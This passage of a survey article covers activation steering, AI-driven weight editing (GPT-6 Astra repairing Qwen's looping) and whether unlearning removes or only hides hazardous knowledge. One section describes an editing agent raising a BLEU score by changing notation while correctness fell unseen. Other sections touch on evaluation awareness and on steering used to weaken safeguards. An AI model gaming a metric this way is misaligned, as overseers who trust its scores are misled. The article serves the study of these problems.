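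Methods differ in which activations they average. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, let the model answer a set of prompts, sort its answers by whether they show the trait, and average over all the tokens of each answer. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used a single token per prompt to build a direction for whether a model treats its situation as a test. A fixed position often landed on padding (filler that makes texts equally long) or the marker that ends a text, so the researchers had to find the right position separately for each model. They chose the closing bracket after the selected multiple-choice option. An editor can't tell from a vector's numbers that it came from the wrong token, and may discover the mistake only when the steering fails.

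### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually choose the layer by trying many. Instead of averaging to get the vector, they may train it by adjusting its numbers until the model produces the desired answers. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained fixed vectors to reproduce the improvement that reinforcement learning had given a model. Vectors in the lower and middle layers recovered most of the improvement, while vectors near the output recovered much less.

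One possible explanation is that a vector added early passes through many more layers, which can turn the same addition into different adjustments for different texts, while a vector added near the output passes through few and mostly makes particular words more likely. This makes it hard for an editor to choose a vector that is both effective and predictable. The late vectors are the easiest to interpret, as lists of words they make more likely, but they steer worst. The effective ones in the middle may not make any particular words more likely.

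The strength α also has to suit the model. Transformers typically rescale the stream to a standard length before each block reads it, so a large addition shrinks the original content. For example, if a stream has length 10 and a steering vector at right angles to it has length 1, then after rescaling to length 1 the original content has a length of 0.89 when α is 5, 0.71 when α is 10 and only 0.20 when α is 50. With α at 50, the later layers receive nearly the same vector at every token. The model starts to repeat itself or write nonsense, and each bad token makes the next one worse because the model's output is fed back in as input. If α is too small, users won't notice any change. The useful range varies from vector to vector, and editors find it by trial and error.

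### Will the same vector work on every input?

An average can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If a vector raises the model's preference for the intended answer by 2 points on 70 questions and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30, the average gain is 1.1 points. An operator who saw only that average would turn the vector on for everyone.

Tan and colleagues found this pattern in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They made mean-difference vectors for dozens of traits from two-choice questions, then measured how the models' response to each question changed as α increased. The effect varied greatly within a single trait, and for some traits it went the wrong way on nearly half of the questions. Part of the variation came from superficial details, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B. Many vectors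 still worked when the experimenters changed the prompt, but several did not. The two models tested are now old, but an average effect can hide this kind of variation in any model.

The effect of steering can depend as much on the model as on the question. *Steering off Course*, from 2025, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, where the original studies had used only a handful. One of the methods compares the predictions of different layers and adds no vector, so it is not steering in the narrow sense. Many of the models did not improve, and some got worse, so a company cannot assume that a method from a published experiment will work on its own chatbot.

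Trained vectors can have the same weakness. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a single vector of 2,048 numbers, on 48,000 examples, to make a language model imitate a small network with random weights. The vector captured about 39 percent of the variation in the answers on new inputs of the same kind. These inputs had all been whole numbers. When the experimenters added 0.5 to each one, the vector failed, but their trained student model still did better than a constant guess. By the five tests, the vector had efficacy but little generality, and tests on familiar inputs did not reveal this.

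Some behaviours respond far more regularly to steering. *Gaze Heads* (2026) steered a model that handles both images and text, using one direction at layer 22 and the same strength throughout. The aim was to flip the model's answer to a forced-choice question about a strip of panels. This worked for 90 percent of three-panel strips and 97 percent of six-panel strips. The success rate was 92 to 99 percent when the question was reworded and 100 percent when the panels were labelled with numbers. The direction that Zavattari and colleagues found for needless questions was similarly dependable.

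These directions probably worked so much better than Tan and colleagues' vectors because of what they represent. A model has to keep track of which panel it is describing to do the task at all. It may have no single internal quantity for a personality trait, in which case averaging examples of the trait gives a mixture that suits some questions and not others. The format of the questions doesn't explain the difference, since Tan and colleagues' questions also offered a fixed choice.

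### Steering compared with prompts and fine-tuning

An operator who can change a model's behaviour by prompting it needs a reason to steer it instead. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the AxBench benchmark to compare prompting with steering on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a given concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings and was zero if any of them was zero, so a method could not score well by forcing the concept in until the text became incoherent.

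In AxBench, prompting beat every other method at steering, and fine-tuning came second. The average score was about 0.89 for prompts and 0.24 for mean-difference vectors. Mean-difference vectors were still among the best tools for detecting whether a concept was present in a text, which shows that a vector that detects a concept well won't necessarily be effective at changing behaviour.

The AxBench task favours prompts, because a model trained to follow instructions will readily mention a concept when asked. There is a better reason to steer when a fault persists despite instructions. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the system prompt against factual sycophancy barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, and a company with that problem would need evidence beyond AxBench to decide what to try next.

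The literature is less helpful than the number of papers suggests. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on methods that need no training and found that 22 of them covered methods meant to reduce unsafe answers or resist attempts to get round safeguards. The papers rarely analysed side effects, and about half tested only models with about 12 billion weights or fewer. Twelve of the papers steered activations, and the overview lists only four of these as checking whether the model began to refuse harmless requests. The original papers were therefore unlikely to detect the loss of general usefulness that Si and colleagues found in their own comparison.

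They also found the original results hard to compare, because the papers used different sets of questions for the same purpose and sometimes defined "safe" differently. Few papers reported how much time or memory their methods needed.

### Vectors for a model's character

The most promising results on flattery come from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which automates the method so that it needs only a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and questions likely to bring it out. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues mainly studied flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up.

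Adding a trait's vector to the activations of two open models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, brought out that trait. Subtracting the vector from a model that had picked up the trait in further training reduced it, but strong steering also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. The researchers then tried steering the model *towards* the unwanted trait during training.

Steering a model toward a trait during training can limit how much of that trait it learns. Suppose the training examples are full of flattery, and fitting them requires the model's activations to move 2 units along the flattery vector. Training would normally change the weights to produce that shift. If steering produces it instead, the weights need little change in that direction, and the shift disappears when the developers turn steering off after training. In the experiments, this limited the unwanted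 change and preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector later.

The further a model's activations moved along a vector during training, the more strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A developer could measure this shift to notice that a model is becoming more prone to flattery before users do.

These results seem to conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues, whose steering barely made Llama less likely to give in to users, but the two studies differed in target and method. The persona vector came from prompting for flattery in general, while Shapira and colleagues wanted the model to keep a correct answer under pressure, and they steered at only one token. If "sycophancy" covers several mechanisms, as they suspect, a vector may control one of them well and hardly affect another.

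The operator also chooses the sign of α, so the same direction can be used to strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that safety and helpfulness share neurons, and that changing those neurons' activations to improve one made the other worse.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

Sun and colleagues see two drawbacks in ordinary steering. It changes every token in the same way, even though a few attention heads and neurons may be responsible for the behaviour. It also intervenes while the model is running, which makes it harder to use with the optimised software that companies use to serve models to many people at once. Steer2Edit uses the steering vector to decide which weights to change, and the edited model then runs normally.

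For a neuron, the method works like this:

1. Compute the cosine between the steering vector v and the neuron's average output. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
2. Leave the neuron alone if the cosine is close to zero.
3. Otherwise, change the neuron's output vector along v, by an amount that grows as the cosine moves further from zero.

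With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a neuron with a cosine of 0.15 stays as it is, and one with a cosine of 0.5 changes three times as much as one with 0.3. The edit strengthens the push of neurons that already favour the trait and weakens the push of those that oppose it. Attention heads receive a rank-one edit on the same principle. The method needs no training because a formula gives every change.

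Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering method by 17.2 percent on safety, 9.8 percent on truthfulness and 12.2 percent on shortening a model's reasoning, at equal performance on other tasks. This is good evidence that choosing which components to edit improves specificity. The tests compared it only with other steering methods, so they don't show whether such an edit would beat a good prompt.

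Sun and colleagues also prove that a rank-one edit that changes a component's output only along v must point along v. An editor therefore knows the direction of each change where it enters the stream, but not what v represents. If the flattery vector also encodes answer length, as in the earlier example, Steer2Edit will write both into the weights.

A weight edit can also be a special case of steering. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show this for an edit meant to reduce repetition in a small Qwen3.5 model.

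### Pushing one neuron at a time

Editors can also steer with a neuron's own output vector, which requires no averaging or training. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer about as well as trained methods. They selected neurons using the passages that activate each one, an automatic description of it and its contribution to the model's output. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search could make the selection. This helps overseers because the model already uses the vector, so they can study its normal use before anyone amplifies it.

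The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from October 2026, shows what happens when someone turns up every neuron in a model. Its makers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" If w is the neuron's output vector, each push had the form

x ← x + cw, where c = ±αr / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. At α = 1, the push is therefore as long as the stream typically is, even if the neuron normally adds very little. The makers tried α = 1.25, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, in that order, and stopped at the first value that gave a coherent reply.

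The 884,736 pushes took 1,891,603 replies, because each push was retried up to three times if the text was incoherent. At least 38 percent of the first attempts must therefore have been incoherent. The original Qwen introduces itself as a language model from Alibaba Cloud, but 34,220 of the final replies, or 3.9 percent, described the speaker as someone or something other than an AI. Pushing up neuron 271 of layer 7, for instance, produced "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

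The experiment used only one question, and the push is so large that the later layers receive a stream quite unlike those in training, so the result doesn't show that Qwen has a smallpox persona stored in layer 7. A neuron that makes the model answer as a virus here may do something else in a conversation about cooking. The labels also came from another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and no human has checked them.

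The same push did not always give the same reply, which is a more serious problem for prediction. The model always picked the most likely next token instead of sampling at random. Yet about a third of the replies under strong pushes changed when only the batch, the group of prompts processed together, was different. Batches can affect the order in which a computer adds numbers, and the resulting rounding errors were probably enough to change a token and everything after it.

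Clear personas were more stable. When the makers reran 580 of them in three different batch layouts, 536 reproduced. This steering is also much stronger than most operators would use to correct a chatbot, and milder steering should be less sensitive to running conditions. But a test of a strong edit under one set of conditions may not show what users will get under another, even with the same weights, vector and prompt.

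### What can the editor know beforehand?

Researchers who steer usually assume that a concept has its own direction, that increasing the steering strength α strengthens that concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. If so, an editor who had tested a vector at one strength could reasonably predict its effect at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built counterexamples to the last two assumptions. At four strengths, one trained vector steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. In another experiment, two vectors each steered well towards their own task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

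Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they do not show how often ordinary vectors would. Someone who holds the usual assumption could object that trained vectors are unnatural and that averages of real activations are better behaved. Hewitt replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd too, that trained vectors generally steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely. He accepts that some directions may be linear.

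His counterexamples mean that an operator who has checked a flattery vector at α = 4 knows little for certain about its effect at α = 6. Two vectors that each passed their own tests also need to be tested together. OpenAI found a similar problem with the reward signals behind GPT-4o's flattery, which had each looked beneficial on their own.

Labels offer limited help with choosing a vector. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread presented ten groups of three to five features with similar short descriptions, but only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Three features in the group for "What is the color of a sapphire?" all seemed to be about blue. Examining the texts that activated them and their effects later in the network revealed differences that were missing from the descriptions. The researchers picked the groups to illustrate this problem,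 so the examples do not show how common it is.

Better tools may narrow the gap. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trained a language model to take a direction and write texts that strongly activate it. The model did this for 89 percent of sparse autoencoder features it had not seen in training, and it identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well as a tool that describes activations in words. The advantage of its texts over such descriptions is that anyone can check them by running the original model on them and measuring how strongly they activate the direction.

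An editor using this tool on a flattery vector might find that long, bland answers activate it as much as compliments do, which would be a reason to make a new vector before steering a chatbot. However, the texts show when a direction is active in normal use, while steering adds it where it would normally be absent. To predict side effects, the editor needs something like the forecasts of Ong and colleagues.

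### A wrong answer predicted in advance

Adrien (2026), in *Des chercheurs sondent le cerveau d'une IA et manipulent sa réponse*, described a more exact kind of control on the French website Techno-Science in October 2026. Researchers gave a model the sum −2 + 3 × −4 and changed its answer from −14 to −34 without changing the question, according to the article. In the original study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's internal representation of the 3 with one for an 8. They had worked out beforehand that the new answer would be −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4.

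Their method rests on a hypothesis about how networks represent structure. Adding together vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would give the same total as for "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues therefore propose that a network combines each element with a role, such as the subject of a sentence or the second number in a sum, and adds up the pairs:

x ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for an element, and each r is a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives each pair of element and role its own pattern. W and b convert the total into the network's coordinates. The researchers fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. When they replaced the model's activations with the formula's output, accuracy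 fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

To make an edit, the editor subtracts the pattern for "3 in this role" and adds the pattern for "8 in this role" at every token and layer where the formula predicts the pattern should appear. An edit counted as a success only if the model gave the correct answer for the altered input.

| Edit | Successes, percent |
|---|---|
| Change a number in a sum | 97.8 |
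| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8 |
| Change which function a piece of code calls | 95 |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 89.2 |
| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3 |

These are unusually good results for predictability, because the experimenters had to name the exact answer in advance and could not count a shift in the right direction as a success. The formula could also represent sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even when the researchers had fitted it without any such sentences.

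When McCoy and colleagues edited only the activations at the token they wanted to change, replacing an element worked almost as well as before, but moving an element to another role worked much less well. The model therefore seems to spread information about structure over many tokens, so editing only the obvious one would often fail.

McCoy and colleagues distinguish their edits from steering, which derives its vectors from averages over other inputs. They derive theirs from an explicit account of how the model represents the whole input, which seems to have made the outcome predictable. Their method required tasks whose structure people already understood, and each edit made the model behave as though it had read a different question with a known answer. An engineer who wants a chatbot to flatter less can't substitute a question in this way, because flattery is a way of answering, not a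 part of the user's message that could be replaced.

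## Can an AI repair another model's weights directly?

McCoy and colleagues could predict their model's new answer because they already understood the structure of the task. With most faults, someone first has to search the network for a cause. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory gave that search to another AI. In their approach, which they call *weight-space programming*, a language model works out what a network's weights do and rewrites them without training the network. In their best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

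### How Astra stopped the loops

In its thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before answering, but it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the token limit. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93 percent of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

The researchers asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics. They gave Astra practice problems, a Python session with the weights loaded, and 50 *forward passes*, each running the model on a batch of problems or texts. They did not let it use gradients, which ordinary training uses to work out how to change each weight. Wang and colleagues point out that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not explain how to fix it.

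The researchers also released Astra's complete logs. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) uses them to reconstruct the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. From the difference between their average activations it built a steering vector u of length 1. It then changed the output vectors of neurons in layers 15 and 19:

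wⱼ → wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u

The component of the neuron's output vector along u is uᵀwⱼ, or a for short. The edit changes it to (1 − α)a. At α = 1 it is zero, so the neuron no longer pushes the residual stream towards looping. At α = 6 it is −5a, so the neuron pushes five times as hard in the opposite direction. For example, if u = (1, 0) and the neuron's vector is (0.3, 0.8), the edited vector is (0, 0.8) at α = 1 and (−1.5, 0.8) at α = 6.

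The formula leaves open which neurons to edit and how large α should be. Astra tried several settings on fresh batches of practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Correct answers, percent |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Every neuron, α = 1 | 33 |
| Every neuron, α = 2 | 43 |
| Every neuron, α = 3 | 48 |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5 |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55 |

For the final edit, Astra chose the 64 neurons in each layer that added the most along u in looping text. Each neuron's output vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or about 0.016 percent of the model. The researchers then tested the edit on questions that Astra had not used. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) gives the results in percent.

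| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

The search took 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours that Astra spent waiting for a service to come back online. According to Barry, finding u took 15 minutes. Choosing the neurons and α took about eight hours and 28 forward passes, the last 17 of which retested an edit Astra had already chosen.

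Astra had no such success with Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Its edits raised that model's MATH-500 score from 6.8 to at most 7.7 percent. Takehi and colleagues interpret the Qwen edit as letting the model finish answers it could already work out, rather than teaching it any mathematics.

### How much did the repair gain?

Qwen's developers warn that this model is prone to looping in thinking mode, which they leave off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes other people's tests of the default setting. One user ran the unedited model with thinking off and the same token limit. The model scored between 44.0 and 51.7 percent on MATH-500, depending on how he counted answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit.

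Jonathan Coletti tested both versions of the model in both modes. The figures are MATH-500 scores in percent.

| | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4 | 45.8 |
| Edited | 50.2 | 43.6 |

Takehi and colleagues reply that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights". That is a fair defence if the experiment is testing whether an AI can find and repair a fault. But for someone who only wants correct answers, the relevant comparison is with the default setting, over which the edited model gains about four points instead of forty. With thinking off, the edit lowered scores by 2.2 points on MATH-500 (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), 1.4 on GSM8K and 1.7 on IFEval. Specificity was therefore good but not perfect, and people who use the model as its developers recommend are the most likely to notice the loss.

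The edited model also needs many tokens to reach its score. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reproduced the result with a score of 52.1 percent at the full token limit. The score fell to 27.5 percent when only answers that finished within 16,000 tokens were counted, and to 6.7 percent with a limit of 4,000.

### Reading weights or running experiments

The MIT post's summary says that Astra can tell what a network was trained to do "just by looking at the raw weights", and then discusses the Qwen repair. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Astra used different techniques for the two results. Astra read raw numbers without tools only in experiments on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, it wrote Python programs, and for Qwen it could also run the model. Honnibal thinks the Qwen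 result shows that Astra can do the work of a human machine-learning engineer, which is a useful ability but different from reading weights.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports a lesser-known experiment that is closer to what overseers need. The researchers gave Astra pairs of small Gemma models and asked which model in each pair was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. After the researchers let it see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the right model in all three pairs. Guessing would achieve that one time in eight, so even the success is weak evidence.

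Wang and colleagues go further than Honnibal, since Astra's repair is the edit they showed to be a special case of steering. If hⱼ is the activation of neuron j and aⱼ is its component along u, the edit changes what the layer adds to the stream by

−α(Σⱼ hⱼaⱼ)u

where the sum covers the edited neurons. The stream always moves along the same direction, by an amount that depends on how active those neurons are. When Wang and colleagues trained a vector to set this amount, the edit became more effective. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's own loops did, so Astra made at least one good choice that a researcher following the usual recipe might not have made.

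Syed measured how selective this built-in steering is. The edited neurons wrote 40 to 56 percent more along u while the model was looping than in answers it finished. The steering is therefore stronger during loops, as it should be, but it is still about two thirds as strong on text that has nothing wrong with it. That could explain the small losses with thinking off, although nobody has tested the connection.

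Barry replaced most of Astra's eight-hour search with a *linear program*, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. He recorded activations from tokens deep inside loops and from tokens well before any loop began. The program searched for the smallest edit that pushed the looping tokens' activations at least a set distance away from u and barely moved the earlier ones. No edit satisfied every constraint, so Barry let the program violate some at a penalty. Each solution took about a minute. The table gives scores in percent from Barry's own tests. It lists fewer than 131,072 changed weights for Astra because rounding left some unchanged.

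| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, Barry's direction | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

The linear program did as well as Astra on mathematics while changing about an eighth as many weights. Even with a direction that Barry computed from the model's own traces, it came within about three points of Astra. But it used the two layers that Astra had picked, so the comparison is a better test of making the edit than of choosing where to make it. Astra's main contribution was to diagnose the fault and find a place where an edit would work.

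### Did the direction matter?

Koltcov and colleagues write that the MIT experiment lacks a comparison with random edits of the same size. Without one, nobody can tell whether the effect came from the direction Astra found or would have come from any disturbance to those layers. However, Barry's list of trials includes a random direction, which scored 12.5 percent, compared with about 9 percent for the unedited model.

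Both statements can be true if "of the same size" is taken strictly. Astra tried a random direction during its search and scored it on practice problems. That trial was a control, but not a matched control for the final edit on the final tests. Barry does not list how many neurons it covered or how large α was. If Astra put a random direction into the same formula, the change was probably smaller, because a vector of 1,024 numbers typically has only about 1/32 of its length along a random direction. In that case, the low score may partly reflect a weaker edit. The trial still makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of layers 15 and 19 would have been enough. An edit to random neurons along u would be a useful additional control.

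For a different comparison, Syed trained small sets of weights on the model's own correct answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model scored 15.4 percent on MATH-500 in thinking mode.

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0 | not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9 | 16.3 |
| 139,750 | 45.5 | 43.4 |

At roughly the size of Astra's edit, training weights at random positions could stop the loops almost as well as training carefully chosen ones. Wang and Veitch found the same with trained edits to random attention heads. A repair that touches 131,072 weights is therefore less precisely targeted than it sounds. However, the trained loop-stopping edits scored only about 46 percent under the MIT researchers' own conditions, six points below Astra's, because they made the model stop early. When the model with 1,398 trained weights finished its thinking,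 it was right 52.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for Astra's version.

### An agent that raises the score it is given

An AI agent also made Koltcov and colleagues' edits for differential equations. The edits improved the notation of a small model's answers but not their correctness. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a lighter model than Astra, and edited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct under the MIT limits of 131,072 weights and 50 evaluations. The agent had to raise BLEU, a score that counts the sequences of symbols that the model's answer shares with a reference answer. The model already solved most of the second-order equations, but it wrote C_1 where the references had C_{1}.

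In all three runs, the agent noticed that the score depended on notation, and it found a different way to change the notation each time. One run edited 64 neurons in layers 15 and 19, another changed two rows of the matrix that converts tokens to vectors and back, and the third edited 85 neurons in the last layer. The score rose on problems the agent had never seen. After the edits, the model solved 76 to 83 percent of the problems on the main test correctly, compared with 81 percent before. A matched random edit barely moved the score. A prompt asking for the references' notation also had little effect, because the model ignored it. The edits were effective and well controlled, but they produced a change in notation that nobody wanted.

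Koltcov and colleagues also scaled one of these edits up and down. The results come from 50 second-order equations.

| Strength of the edit | BLEU | Correct solutions, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 86 |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 80 |
| 1.25 | 0.578 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 0.542 | 40 |

BLEU hardly changes at first and then jumps, because the edit changes the text only when it makes a different token the most likely. At a strength of 1.5, BLEU is still well above its starting point, but the model solves fewer than half as many equations as it did before the edit. The agent did not see this correctness check, and an overseer who relied on the agent's score would also have missed the damage.

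The same agent did much better on a second task, where the score measured something useful: sorting short Reddit comments into seven classes, six emotions and "neutral". The unedited model named one of the seven in only 39 percent of its answers, and its most common reply was "sympathetic", which was not one of them. On the main test, the agent's edits raised macro-F1, an average over the classes that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. Accuracy rose from 8 percent to between 39 and 45 percent.

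In two of the three runs, the agent trained a simple classifier to recognise the emotion from the model's last internal state, then wrote the classifier into the weights that score the seven label words. The model's activations already carried the information, and the edit connected it to the answer. An edit that only forced the model to pick one of the seven words left macro-F1 at 0.101, so the improvement did not come from restricting the answers to valid labels. A fixed procedure with no language model reached 0.424, but it used the weight rows that the agent had selected. As with Barry's linear program, standard methods could do the rest once an AI had decided where to intervene.

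A pruning task on the same comments shows how an edit can have a side effect that the chosen score doesn't measure. The agent had to delete as many neurons as possible while preserving the model's ability to rank the seven labels. In one run, it deleted 55 percent of the MLP neurons and met that condition on the main test, but the share of answers in which the model named one of the seven labels fell from 39 to 7 percent.

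### What was known before the edit?

Astra's diagnosis was that the neurons' push along u helps to cause the loops. If so, removing the push should reduce them, and at α = 1 it did. The diagnosis did not imply that reversing the push would work better than removing it, or that 64 neurons per layer would be enough, and Astra learned both by trial. The held-out tests are sound evidence that the finished edit works, since Astra had not tuned it on those questions, but they don't show that anyone knew the effect beforehand.

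Results with fewer forward passes support this reading. The edited model scored 12.3 percent on MATH-500 when the researchers allowed 10 passes, and 14.1 percent when they allowed 25. On IFEval, the 25-pass edit scored lower than the 10-pass edit, at 39.9 percent against 49.0. Maier notes that each setting was run only once, so the differences may be due to chance as much as to the number of passes.

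*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* measured that luck more directly by having Astra search three times for a mathematics edit to the same Qwen model. The gains on MATH-500 were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. All three edits changed the same matrix in layer 23, but the best changed 1,023 weights, the worst about a million and the other nearly two million. In six of 16 searches across two model sizes, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. This caution was justified, since its best mathematics edit on the larger model gained 29.69 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 on the final test.

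The effect of combining edits is no easier to predict. Syed added Astra's edit to one of the trained edits, both of which worked alone. At full strength, the combination scored 49.7 percent, slightly less than Astra's edit. With the trained edit at half strength, it scored 62.2 percent, ten points more than Astra's edit, and the answers were about half as long. Syed tried three strengths on the test questions themselves, so the 62.2 percent is somewhat inflated, but quarter strength also scored 59.8 percent. Syed could not tell which strength to use from what was known about the two edits separately.

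The strongest evidence of foresight in the MIT work comes from a much smaller network, with 172,000 weights, that drives a simulated car. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and it failed in all 256 recorded attempts. Astra read the raw weights and one recorded failure, then changed 3.5 percent of the weights in a single edit, without being able to run the network to check. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Astra must have worked out a sufficient change before seeing its effect, which is what foreseeability requires. However, it did so for only one task, and on a network about five thousand times smaller than Qwen3.5-0.8B.

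Trial and error was a reasonable substitute in Qwen's case because the fault spoiled nine answers in ten and a program could mark the results. Fifty batches of practice problems would reveal very little about a fault or side effect that appears in one conversation in a hundred thousand.

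## Do edits remove what a model knows or only hide it?

Astra's repair of Qwen passed tests on questions that Astra had never used, but those tests measured only the model's behaviour, not what was left in its weights. If a chatbot stops explaining how to break into computer networks after an edit, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it and fail to produce it when someone asks in the usual way. It would get the same score in either case. The difference would appear later, when a user worded the request unusually or a developer trained the model on something else and the knowledge came back. An overseer who relies on the score to approve an edit therefore needs to know whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

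Most of the evidence comes from *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability. Knowledge is more convenient to study than a behaviour like flattery, because factual questions have right answers but people can disagree about what counts as flattery.

### What the usual test measures

An unlearning experiment needs a *forget set*, covering what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, covering what it should keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of forgetting. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that people could misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the benchmark uses MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, to check what the model has kept. Ideally, a model's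 WMDP score would fall to about 25 percent, the expected score from guessing among four options, and its MMLU score would not change. The two scores therefore measure efficacy and specificity, but not durability.

One simple method, *gradient difference*, trains the model to minimise

loss = −L_forget + αL_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain measure how badly the model predicts the forget set and the retain set. The minus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, and α sets how strongly training preserves its performance on the retain set.

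Li and colleagues introduced a different method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which disturbs the activations in some layers when the text is hazardous and preserves them for other text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a study from a 2024 research programme, found that RMU works mostly by adding a large amount of "junk" to the residual stream in hazardous contexts, which makes the model incoherent. When the researchers removed the junk, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered much, but not all, of the hazardous knowledge.

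### How can anyone tell whether a fact is gone?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 and that a model had learned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

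I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing is no help in predicting the other.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They collected facts that are practically impossible to guess from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Relearning the year of one event should not reveal the year of another, so if the model recovered the 157 facts, they must have been in its weights all along.

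The study scored each method by its *recovery rate*, the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. In a hypothetical case where the original scored 80 percent and the unlearned model 72 percent, the rate would be 90 percent. The study tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 percent. For facts learned in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent.

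Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. When RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy to 25 percent on material the model was supposed to retain, the model still recovered most of the historical dates it was meant to unlearn.

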